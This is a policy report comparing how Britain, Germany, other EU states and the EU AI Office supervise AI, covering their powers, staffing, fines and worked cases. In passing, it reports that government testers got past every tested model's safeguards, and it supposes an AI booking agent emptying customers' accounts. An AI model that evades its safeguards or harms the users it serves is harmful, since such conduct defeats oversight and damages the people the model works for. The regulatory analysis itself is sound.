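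Until now, radio spectrum licence fees have paid for Ofcom's online safety work. Companies and individuals, from mobile operators to taxi firms and amateur radio enthusiasts, hold more than 413,000 of these licences. Ofcom passes most of the fees to the government but may keep some to fund work it cannot yet charge for. It kept £87.4 million for online safety in 2025/26. The Act requires Ofcom to recover these costs from online companies whose worldwide revenue exceeds a threshold, and Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window* gives 2026/27 as the first charging year.

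This arrangement let Ofcom hire people well before it could charge technology companies fees. Ministers could use a similar arrangement for AI, since the Crime and Policing Act lets them make AI providers pay fees to Ofcom. But a threshold based on revenue may miss a young company with a very capable model and few customers.

### The AI Security Institute

The government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, alongside its international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. The Institute belongs to a government department and is not a regulator. Its main job is to find out what the most capable models can do, especially whether they can help with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and whether people could lose control of the models.

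In 2025 the Institute said on its recruitment pages that it had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, some of whom had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. That is slightly less than Ofcom had for online safety that year, but the Institute studies dozens of models instead of supervising 100,000 services. It advertised senior research jobs at up to £145,000, while three-quarters of Ofcom's staff earned less than about £90,000 in pay and benefits in 2025/26.

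Developers give the Institute access to their models voluntarily, including to some models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to testing before release, although several companies had agreed at Bletchley to allow it. By the end of that year the Institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the Institute said that it had tested more than 30 models and that its experts had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried to break, though some had become much harder to break. An incident the Institute disclosed in July 2026 showed that its tests also carry risks.

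No statute requires a developer to give the Institute access to its models. The developer can choose which version of a model to provide, when, and for how long. If the Institute finds a dangerous capability, it can tell the developer and warn ministers, but it cannot make the developer fix the problem or delay the release. It also cannot fine a company that stops cooperating.

### Why Britain separated expertise from powers

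The division goes back to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper the Conservative government published in March 2023. Ministers rejected a new AI regulator, which they thought would add complexity and duplicate existing regulators' work. They instead asked those regulators to apply five broad principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, within their own fields. Ministers did not put the principles into law, because they worried that early legislation would hold back innovation and soon be out of date. They also planned a central team to watch for risks that crossed sectors.

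That plan dealt mainly with uses of AI. Later in 2023 the government became more worried about the most capable models and built up the Institute to study them, but did not give it a statutory basis. In February 2024 the government offered regulators £10 million to improve their AI skills. It also accepted that developers of highly capable general-purpose models would probably need binding rules at some point.

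The Labour Party promised such rules before the July 2024 election, and the new government said in its first King's Speech that it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. Ministers talked of making the companies' voluntary commitments binding and giving the Institute a legal footing, but then repeatedly put off a bill. More than two years after that speech, the Institute still has no statutory powers, and the government has legislated on narrower subjects such as AI-generated abuse images.

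The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London data and AI research body, has criticised both parts of this arrangement. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) argued that existing regulators leave large gaps. Nobody comprehensively regulates recruitment, for instance, so nobody would be clearly responsible for applying the principles to a hiring tool. It also doubted that regulators had the powers and money for the work. *Safety first?* (2024) argued that the government's testers depended too much on the goodwill of the companies they were testing, and that tests have limited value unless someone can act on the results. The institute wanted the testers to be part of a wider system of regulation, with powers to compel access and to keep unsafe products off the market.

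The government has defended this approach by arguing that regulators understand their own industries better than a new body would, that voluntary agreements can begin at once, and that a law written too soon could lock in the wrong requirements. Ofcom's experience gives the last point some support, since the Online Safety Act was soon a poor fit for chatbots. But this is a reason to make the statute flexible, and it does not explain why testers should have no right of access at all. The voluntary approach has worked better since 2024 than its critics feared, because developers have given the testers access to their models. It has not yet been tested in the situation that matters most, when a company wants to release a model and the testers think it should not.

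### Joining the two

Suppose the AI Security Institute finds, a month before a model's release, that the model can write working attacks on mobile network equipment. Ofcom is responsible for the security of those networks. In September 2026 it began discussing with industry how AI could help defend them. Ofcom could press the operators to protect their equipment, but neither Ofcom nor the Institute could order the developer to hold the model back. A minister could ask the developer to wait, but the developer could refuse.

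Cooperation is more likely to work where Ofcom already has power over the provider, or soon will. If the planned regulations for chatbots take effect, the Institute could, with a minister's authorisation, test whether AI tools can make child abuse images, and Ofcom could order the provider to fix any problems the Institute finds. The Online Safety Act also lets Ofcom obtain a report from an outside expert, or "skilled person", so it does not have to employ every specialist itself.

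Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003, which Ofcom cited in refusing to disclose its unpaid fines, also restricts what it can pass to other organisations. One exception covers disclosures that help Ofcom do its own job, so it could probably show a developer's documents to the Institute to get advice on a case. Ofcom is less likely to be able to hand them over for the Institute's own research. What the Institute can share with Ofcom depends on what it has promised developers in return for access, and a company that shared an unreleased model in confidence may object if the results reach a regulator.

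Even when the Institute can share a result, Ofcom has to be able to defend it in court, where the developer's lawyers will ask who ran the test, on which version of the model, and whether anyone can repeat it. A finding good enough to discuss privately with the developer may not be good enough for that. Ofcom would want the Institute to keep records suitable for court from the start, which would slow its testing.

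The best reason for keeping the testers separate from the regulator is that developers might share less with the Institute if they expected its findings to lead to orders and fines. Ofcom's dealings with platforms suggest that this danger is real but limited. Meta has sued Ofcom repeatedly but, according to Cheshire, still engages with it, and Snapchat changed its risk assessment for an enforcement team that could fine it. Parliament could also give the testers a legal right of access and leave the power to punish with another body. Under its present statutes, Ofcom could not take on that enforcement role for cyberattacks or loss of control, however closely it worked with the Institute.

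## Germany and other EU states: telecom regulators as AI Act supervisors

Germany has given its communications regulator a much broader AI role than Britain has given Ofcom. On 29 July 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur, or Federal Network Agency, became the country's main supervisor under the EU's AI Act. It already regulated electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways, and it now oversees AI products used in offices, schools and power grids. The European Commission's AI Office, not the Bundesnetzagentur, supervises the general-purpose models inside those products.

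The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide who gets a job or a university place. For some other uses it requires only disclosure, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Each EU country had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority to enforce these rules. Germany was almost a year late. According to *EU AI Act Implementation* (2026), a legal analysis of the German bill, an unofficial draft circulated in December 2024, but a federal election two months later slowed the work. The cabinet did not approve a bill until February 2026.

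### What the Bundesnetzagentur received

The resulting law is known as the KI-MIG, from the German for AI market surveillance and promotion of innovation. Under this law (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), the Bundesnetzagentur enforces the AI Act unless the law names another authority. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) lists its main fields as AI in radio equipment and certain systems used in worker management, critical infrastructure and education. It also enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules in the areas it is responsible for.

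Market surveillance is a method from product safety. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Market surveillance*, a guide for companies, describes it as checking samples of products on the market, reading their technical documents, following up complaints and acting on any breach. The agency already did this for radio equipment, so it had more relevant experience than its telecoms background suggests. But engineers cannot measure whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly the way they can measure whether a transmitter keeps to its frequency.

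The agency also runs the central complaints office for the whole AI Act and is Germany's contact point for the Commission and other EU countries. A new coordination and competence centre inside the agency gives other German authorities expert help with difficult AI cases when they request it. The centre also tries to get them to interpret the Act consistently, but it cannot legally overrule the authority in charge of a case.

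The agency must also set up at least one "regulatory sandbox", where companies can develop and test new AI systems under official supervision before selling them. Small companies, universities and research institutes get priority. The sandbox is meant to help companies that want assistance in complying with the law, and the state does not use it to examine the most capable models.

The law creates a separate chamber within the agency for the most sensitive government uses of AI, such as those in policing, border control, courts and elections. Its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, who may take no instructions when they sit in it. The chamber reports to parliament every year. It does not cover AI used by the public bodies of the 16 federal states, which employ most German police officers.

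### What other authorities kept

The Bundesnetzagentur calls the German system "hybrid", because companies that already have a supervisor generally keep it:

- BaFin, the financial supervisor, oversees AI directly connected with a regulated financial activity, such as software that scores loan applications. The law lists 25 types of firm to which this applies, from banks to crowdfunding services.
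- Product-safety authorities oversee AI in products they already check, such as medical devices.
- State authorities oversee AI used by their state's own public bodies, including state schools.
- The state media authorities oversee AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising. German broadcasting is a matter for the states, so the country's telecoms regulator has little say over AI-generated news.
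- The finance ministry has to agree before the Bundesnetzagentur can act against a federal tax authority's AI. If they cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case.

The Bundesrat, the chamber of parliament that represents the states, wanted the federal agency to do more. In March 2026 it proposed deleting the paragraph that left AI in regulated products with the product-safety authorities (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026), but the final law kept the paragraph.

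By contrast, the *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) from the KI Bundesverband, an industry association, puts fragmented responsibilities in the states first on its list of problems with the bill. A company that sells the same tutoring software to state schools across Germany could have to deal with 16 authorities. States may hand their supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, which would solve the problem if enough of them did.

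### Why Germany chose an existing regulator

The government explained its choice in a written answer to members of parliament, *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). It had considered a single authority for all AI systems, possibly based on a treaty between the states, and rejected the idea mainly because there was no time to set one up before the EU's deadline. It had also considered leaving everything to the states, but feared they would apply the Act differently.

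The government considered having the federal data protection commissioner supervise the most sensitive systems, but decided against it to keep AI supervision together and avoid conflicting interpretations. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a German research institute for the digital society, notes that an earlier draft of the law also cited data protection authorities' lack of experience in regulating products. The state data protection authorities publicly objected to being left out.

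The government's reasons for choosing the Bundesnetzagentur were mostly practical. It needed an existing independent federal authority, and the Bundesnetzagentur had just taken on oversight of online platforms. The government did not argue that a telecoms regulator understands AI better than a specialist body would.

### A complaint about a hiring tool

According to *Personal Liability and a New Regulator* (2026), a German business news report, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including hiring tools, will apply from December 2027 after a change to the Act in 2026. Suppose a woman applies for a job with a logistics company in Bremen in early 2028. The company ranks applicants with software from a Munich firm, and the software sends each CV to an American developer's general-purpose model. The company rejects her within minutes, and she suspects that the software marked her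 down for the three years she spent at home with her children.

A complainant can write to the Bundesnetzagentur. If she writes to another market surveillance authority by mistake, that authority has to forward her complaint. The Bundesnetzagentur also has to pass it to any other public body that protects the rights at stake. *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), a guide to the bill by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, gives anti-discrimination bodies as an example.

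The Bundesnetzagentur would investigate this case itself, because the employer is a private company and the software helps manage workers. If she had applied to a state university, the complaint would go to an authority in that state. If she had applied to a bank, the Bundesnetzagentur would probably still be in charge. BaFin supervises banks, but recruitment is probably not "directly connected" with a regulated financial activity.

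Its investigators would have strong powers over the Munich firm. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists access to documentation, data sets and source code, as well as remote monitoring. Under the KI-MIG, the agency can inspect the software over a technical connection and bring in outside specialists. It could, for example, submit hundreds of pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break, and compare the rankings.

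If the software fails, the agency can order the firm to correct it or take it off the market. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million for the worst breaches. The KI-MIG adds fines of up to €50,000 for failures such as not handing over required documents. The same limit applies to an employer that fails to give a rejected applicant the explanation the Act requires. The Bundesnetzagentur cannot fine public bodies.

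Suppose the tests show that the Munich firm's own code is sound, but that the model gives lower scores to women with career breaks. The firm cannot retrain the model, but the agency can order it to remove dates from CVs before they reach the model, use another model, or stop selling the software. Any of these would protect later applicants in Bremen. The agency cannot order the American developer to change the model, because the KI-MIG applies only to AI systems. It can report its findings to the AI Office, which would then decide whether to pursue a case against the developer. In the meantime, other hiring tools built on the same model may have the same fault.

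The German complaints system could help regulators notice problems that appear in several sectors. When another market surveillance authority receives a complaint and handles it itself, it must send the Bundesnetzagentur a copy. The agency should therefore see complaints about a bank's loan software, a hospital's medical device and a city's benefits system, even though it supervises none of them. German authorities must also tell one another about findings that may matter to their work, and can share business secrets when strictly necessary. Ofcom has less freedom to share what it learns.

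This arrangement comes closer to a view across sectors than anything in the British system of regulators, but it has gaps. The complaints office must forward complaints but need not check whether several of them involve the same model. A rejected applicant rarely knows which model ranked her, so her complaint may not name it. Complaints also reveal only faults that people notice, so they help little with frontier risks.

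### Posts and money

In its bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the government estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 43 posts, 33.2 for its AI Act work and 9.8 for support such as personnel and IT. It also expected running costs of €6.3 million a year, mainly for IT systems, the sandbox and a connection to an EU database. Other federal bodies would need fewer posts, including 13 at the cybersecurity agency.

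The bill puts the total cost to German authorities at about €49 million a year. Two-thirds of this would fall on the states and municipalities, which shows that much of the work lies outside the central authority.

The bill did not fund the 43 posts. The responsible ministry was to cover them from its own budget, with the details left to future budget rounds. On 26 August 2026, four weeks after the law took effect, Moraht (2026) reported in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* ("Supervision without supervisors"), an article for the specialist news service Tagesspiegel Background, that the government planned no further posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms. The gap between the agency's staff and its calculated need was by then "huge". That year the agency had also become the main supervisor for the Data Act, another EU law, and it was about to take on rules for political advertising.

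On 1 January 2026 the agency employed the equivalent of 3,033 full-time staff, of whom about 34 worked on supervision under the Digital Services Act and the AI Act combined. Most of the 34 were presumably working on platforms, since the KI-MIG had not yet passed. The team included lawyers, economists, IT specialists and social scientists. When members of parliament asked what qualifications the AI supervisors would have, the government replied that it could not yet say. It expected the agency to manage its digital work by setting priorities, improving its procedures and using AI itself.

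A shortage of staff could weaken supervision by letting some tests of high-risk AI systems go ahead without review. A company that wants to test such a system on real people outside a sandbox must submit a plan to the responsible authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved.

Demand for the agency's advice has been modest so far. It opened an AI Service Desk in July 2025 to explain the Act, mainly to small companies. By late January 2026 people had opened its web pages more than 50,000 times but sent only about 90 enquiries. Of the 55 that came from companies and public bodies, five were about high-risk AI. That number will probably rise as the rules for those systems get closer to taking effect.

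### The agency's record on platforms

The Bundesnetzagentur has been Germany's Digital Services Act coordinator since May 2024. It received 824 complaints that year and forwarded 87 to other EU countries, according to its *Digital Services Coordinator publishes 2024 activity report* (2025). Complaints rose to 2,033 in 2025. Users mostly complained that a platform had restricted their account or removed a post without a proper explanation, or that its system for reporting illegal content was hard to use.

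Most complaints concern very large platforms based in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator has to handle them. The Bundesnetzagentur forwarded 255 complaints to other countries in 2025, 237 of them to Ireland, according to its *Activity report 2025* (2026). For each one, the agency's staff had to translate the documents into English and enter them by hand in an EU database.

The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) reported that it opened 26 cases of its own in 2025. They mainly concerned poor systems for reporting illegal content and handling complaints, and marketplaces that did not properly identify their traders. It imposed no fines. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, pointed out that 2,033 complaints had led to only 26 cases, and that the three other German authorities with duties under the law had not imposed any fines either. Comparing cases with complaints is a little unfair, because the agency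 has no power to open cases over most of the complaints it receives.

By June 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur had opened 42 cases and closed 14. In most of the closed cases, according to its *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026), the company changed its service after the agency wrote to it describing the suspected breach. The agency had to issue a formal demand for information only once. It had also told more than 100 online platforms to register with an EU transparency database. More than two-thirds did so, and the agency was preparing fine proceedings against four of the others. In January it had requested information from eBay, its best-known target, and five months later it was still assessing the reply.

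Ofcom, by contrast, has collected hardly any of its online safety fines. The German agency's letters probably worked better because it deals only with companies that are based in Germany or have a legal representative there, and it has not had to pursue an anonymous forum abroad. In cases against the largest platforms, it helps the European Commission, which fined X €120 million in December 2025. When the Commission investigated X over Grok, for instance, the agency collected information from organisations in Germany and sent it to the Commission.

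This record suggests that the Bundesnetzagentur could get a Munich software firm to correct a hiring tool, perhaps without a fine. It is weaker evidence of how the agency would handle foreign AI companies. Complaints about a platform go to the regulator in the country where the company is based, but a market surveillance authority oversees the AI systems sold in its own country. The Bundesnetzagentur will therefore oversee hiring software that an American or Irish company sells in Germany. It will have to deal with more large foreign companies under the AI Act than it has under the Digital Services Act, so far with hardly any additional staff.

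### What other EU countries chose

Most EU countries were late too. In June 2026, ten months after the deadline, only nine of the 27 member states had named both kinds of authority that the Act requires, according to a list kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Twelve had met part of the requirement or published a proposal, and six had named nobody.

Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026), an April survey of 19 countries, found nine that had given or planned to give their telecoms regulators powers to enforce the Act: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden. Several of these plans, including Germany's, were still proposals at the time. The regulators' roles also differ widely. Sweden's would coordinate the whole system, while in Luxembourg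 the proposed lead authority is the data protection commission rather than the telecoms regulator.

The Future of Life Institute's list shows how varied the lead authorities are:

| Country | Lead authority or contact point | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | In place, with all the main functions |
| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority | In place |
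| Slovenia | Agency for Communication Networks and Services (AKOS) | In place, alongside other authorities |
| Finland | Transport and Communications Agency | In place, alongside other authorities |
| Sweden | Post and Telecom Authority | Proposed |
| Belgium | Institute for Postal Services and Telecommunications | Expected |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | In place |
| Ireland | Enterprise minister, then a new National AI Office | 15 authorities in place, Office planned |
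| Spain | Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency | In place, with part of the law still in draft |
| Poland | New Commission on Development and Safety of AI | Bill through the lower house |

A communications regulator leads AI Act supervision, or is due to, in about ten of the 27 EU countries, depending on how one counts bodies such as the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure. By comparison, 24 countries chose telecoms or media regulators to coordinate the Digital Services Act. Governments seem to have found the case for a communications regulator less obvious for AI, which is used in every industry, than for social media.

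Ireland spread the work most widely. Its 15 authorities include the central bank, the media regulator, the data protection commission and the health and safety authority, according to Kroet's Euronews report, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*. An Irish bank can therefore deal with a supervisor that already knows it. But all 15 authorities need staff who understand AI, and someone has to decide which of them handles a case that involves several. The government planned to set up a National AI Office by 2 August 2026 to coordinate them.

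Spain instead created a new agency for AI in 2023, before the AI Act passed. The agency can hire specifically for AI and does not have to weigh AI against broadband or postal services when setting priorities. But other Spanish authorities also supervise AI in their own sectors.

Small countries have particular reason to use an existing regulator. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, handled 32 complaints under the Digital Services Act in 2025 and referred 11 of them to other countries, according to its *Annual Report on Activities under the Digital Services Act for 2025*. A separate AI agency with a similar workload would have trouble keeping specialists busy. Larger countries also want to share scarce experts. France plans a common pool of technical skills for its authorities, much like Germany's coordination centre.

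### When the central body is a telecoms regulator

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, September 2026) maps 72 authorities in 30 European countries. It classifies 67 per cent of the countries as "federated", meaning that existing sector authorities share the work, and eight countries (26.7 per cent) as "centralised". Spain is the most prominent of the eight. Germany and Belgium are also in this group, and in both the central body is the telecoms regulator.

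Whether one authority or many should supervise AI is a separate question from whether the main authority should be new. Cyprus gives nearly all AI supervision to its existing communications regulator, which makes that regulator the central body too. Poland plans a new body. Ireland uses many existing authorities and intends to add a new office to coordinate them. Germany has one existing regulator for a large group of AI uses and dozens of other authorities for the rest.

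The classifications are also uncertain. The mapping does not name Cyprus among its eight centralised countries, although the Future of Life Institute cites Cyprus as its example of a centralised model. The mapping includes the Netherlands, where a draft law would divide the work among ten authorities. Germany could reasonably be classed as centralised or not, since the Bundesnetzagentur receives all the complaints but investigates only some of them. The number of "centralised" countries is therefore weak evidence of how well any of them supervises AI.

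The choice between a new agency and an existing regulator affects how AI systems are supervised. A dedicated agency such as Spain's may find it easier to recruit specialists, while the Bundesnetzagentur could start with existing offices, procedures and experience of product checks. But in the hiring case, Spain's agency would face the same limit as the Bundesnetzagentur. It could make the software firm change or withdraw its product, and would then have to turn to the AI Office if the fault lay in the model.

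## European Union: the AI Office as central supervisor of general-purpose models

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises the developers of general-purpose models for all 27 member states. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate these developers, restrict their models and fine them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, also made the Office responsible for supervising many products that would otherwise have fallen to national authorities such as the Bundesnetzagentur.

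### Why models went to the Commission

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the duties of model developers and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office (Mishcon de Reya, online guide). The purpose, according to Recital 162, is to make the best use of expertise at EU level (European Commission, online edition of the Act).

A general-purpose model is the same across the EU, so if national authorities supervised it, either all 27 would have to examine it or most would have to wait for the country where the developer has its European office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed EU data protection law, where some national authorities lack resources and apply the rules inconsistently. Platform regulation has a similar bottleneck, since most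 of the complaints that Germany's Bundesnetzagentur has to forward go to Ireland. People who can test frontier models are also scarce, and a central office needs only one team of them.

The disadvantage is that national authorities cannot take over if the AI Office does nothing. They can only ask the Commission to act. Since 31 July 2026, companies that build products on a model have been able to complain to the Commission about its developer through a dedicated channel (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). In the Bremen hiring case, the Munich software firm could use this channel against the American developer. But it would have to allege a breach of the Act's duties for models, which do not include a general duty to make a model fair.

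### Which models the law covers

Schwab and colleagues trace the regulatory concept of general-purpose AI to the AI Act. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The definition applies however a company releases the model, so it covers a model that anyone can download as well as one behind a paid chatbot. It excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

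The Act imposes further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The same website's page on *Article 55* defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on it. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Help with cyberattacks clearly fits this definition. Discrimination could also fit if a fault in one very capable model affected hiring across Europe.

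The law presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models gives a rough estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. If the developer doubles the number of parameters and uses the same data, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

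Wang and colleagues object that computing power is a poor guide to harm. They are partly right, because better training methods can produce a dangerous model with fewer operations, though the Commission can change the threshold as technology develops. The objection would matter more if the threshold decided which models to ban, but crossing it only brings extra duties, including testing what the model can do.

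Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of these models, so the AI Office can learn of a model before the public does.

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains. Article 55 adds the duties for systemic-risk models. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces most of them:

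- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the computers it runs on, against cyberattacks.

Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model. It covers some activity before release, since it mentions risks from development. But research and prototyping are excluded, so it is arguable whether the article applies to a model that causes damage during a company's own tests.

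These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply with the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, but the Act still applies to it. Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

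### From a request for documents to a fine

Officials would normally begin with Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand the documentation a developer must keep and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The AI Office can ask a chatbot company about its hacking tests because the developer has a duty to assess that risk, whereas Ofcom will have no clear basis for asking.

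The Office can test the model itself under Article 92 if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such tests work. The European Commission can demand the model's parameters, its source code and access to the computers that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logs of what the testers do. A company that read those logs would learn the test questions and might prepare its next model for them.

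The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or with any other AI provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This guards against an obvious conflict of interest, but it could rule out some of the best testers, because developers also hire them.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request changes from a developer, such as steps to meet its documentation and copyright duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. The developer may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make legally binding. A developer that ignores a request can be fined.

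The same article lets the Commission restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw or recall it. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings. Under the implementing regulation, it can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and the developer appears, on initial review, to have broken the Act. British ministers could only ask a developer to hold back a model that can attack mobile networks, but the Commission could order it to do so, at least in the EU.

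This emergency power does not stop people outside the EU from using the model, and a recall cannot retrieve downloaded copies. A developer might also challenge the power in court, because it appears in the Commission's procedural rules and not in the articles of the Act that list the Commission's powers over models.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine for a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently:

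maximum fine = the greater of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. One with €100 million could face up to €15 million, or 15 per cent of its turnover. For the larger company, the British Online Safety Act would allow a fine of about €2 billion and the EU's Digital Services Act €1.2 billion, so the AI Act has the lowest ceiling of the three. Still, Christoph puts 3 per cent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion.

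The maximum fine is the same for a developer that gives false information or refuses access to its model, so a company cannot lower its maximum by hiding alarming test results.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. It has five years after the conduct ends to impose the fine, and longer if it takes certain steps in the meantime. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

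The AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "a first tool of choice", and keeps formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that publicly urged the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Christoph suggests sending information requests to every signatory of the code early on, so that answering them becomes routine. That seems sensible, because a first request sent after an accident would look like an accusation and would reach the developer when it had most reason to be careful with its answers.

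### What the Digital Omnibus moved

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. The AI Office already had a role in supervising AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The Omnibus makes the Office solely responsible for these systems, including when the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. It also makes the Office responsible for AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model.

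Some fields stay with national authorities even when a model's developer supplies the system. They include regulated products such as medical devices, critical infrastructure and the courts, along with systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The new division works out as follows:

| AI system or company | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models | AI Office |
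| Grok on X | AI Office |
| The standalone Grok | AI Office |
| A hiring tool sold by the developer of its model | AI Office |
| The Munich firm's hiring tool, built on another company's model | Bundesnetzagentur |
| A German employer that uses either hiring tool | Bundesnetzagentur |
| A model developer's software for medical devices or power grids | National authorities |

The AI Office therefore supervises both versions of Grok, whereas Ofcom's powers over illegal images do not cover the standalone app. Since 2 December 2026, the Office has also been responsible for enforcing a ban on companies supplying AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against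 them.

In the British example, a man asks a chatbot for a sexual picture of a colleague. EU law would require the provider of a standalone chatbot to have such safeguards. The ban would not cover a picture of her in her underwear, because it applies only to pictures that reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. British law has a similar gap.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can enforce orders with daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year. It can also recover the cost of a case from a company that broke the rules.

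If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects a fault in a developer's own hiring tool, it can no longer investigate the developer itself. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. That is a long wait for rejected applicants, and any investigation would take more time.

Under the Omnibus, providers of high-risk systems that the Office supervises must report serious incidents to it, and the Office passes the information to the authority in the provider's country. Since the Office also receives incident reports about models, it is better placed than any national authority to notice when several products have the same fault. But other companies that build products on those models report incidents to national authorities first, so the Office will not automatically see them.

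Limits on sharing information within the Commission are a further obstacle. The team that enforces the Digital Services Act and the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, now both have responsibilities for Grok on X. According to the Omnibus's recitals, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. X could therefore object if the AI Office wanted to use documents that X had given to the Digital Services Act team.

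Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents complicate the division of supervision between the AI Office and national authorities and could delay intervention. A travel company might build a booking agent on another firm's model and connect it to dozens of outside services. The national authority would supervise the travel company, and the AI Office would supervise the model's developer. If the agent started emptying customers' accounts, each regulator would first have to work out whether the firm it supervises was at fault.

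### Staff and outside experts

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. The two teams closest to enforcement were regulation and compliance, with 34 people, and AI safety, with 38. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts for the Office's new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all the new posts went to these two teams, they would have 110 people combined.

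In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no rules to enforce, had more than twice as many technical staff as the AI safety team has now. Touzet counted only about 35 enforcement staff at the AI Office and concluded that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This would be manageable if the office supervised only models, but the Omnibus has added chatbots, hiring tools and the AI features of every very large platform, and each of these can produce complaints from anywhere in the EU. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

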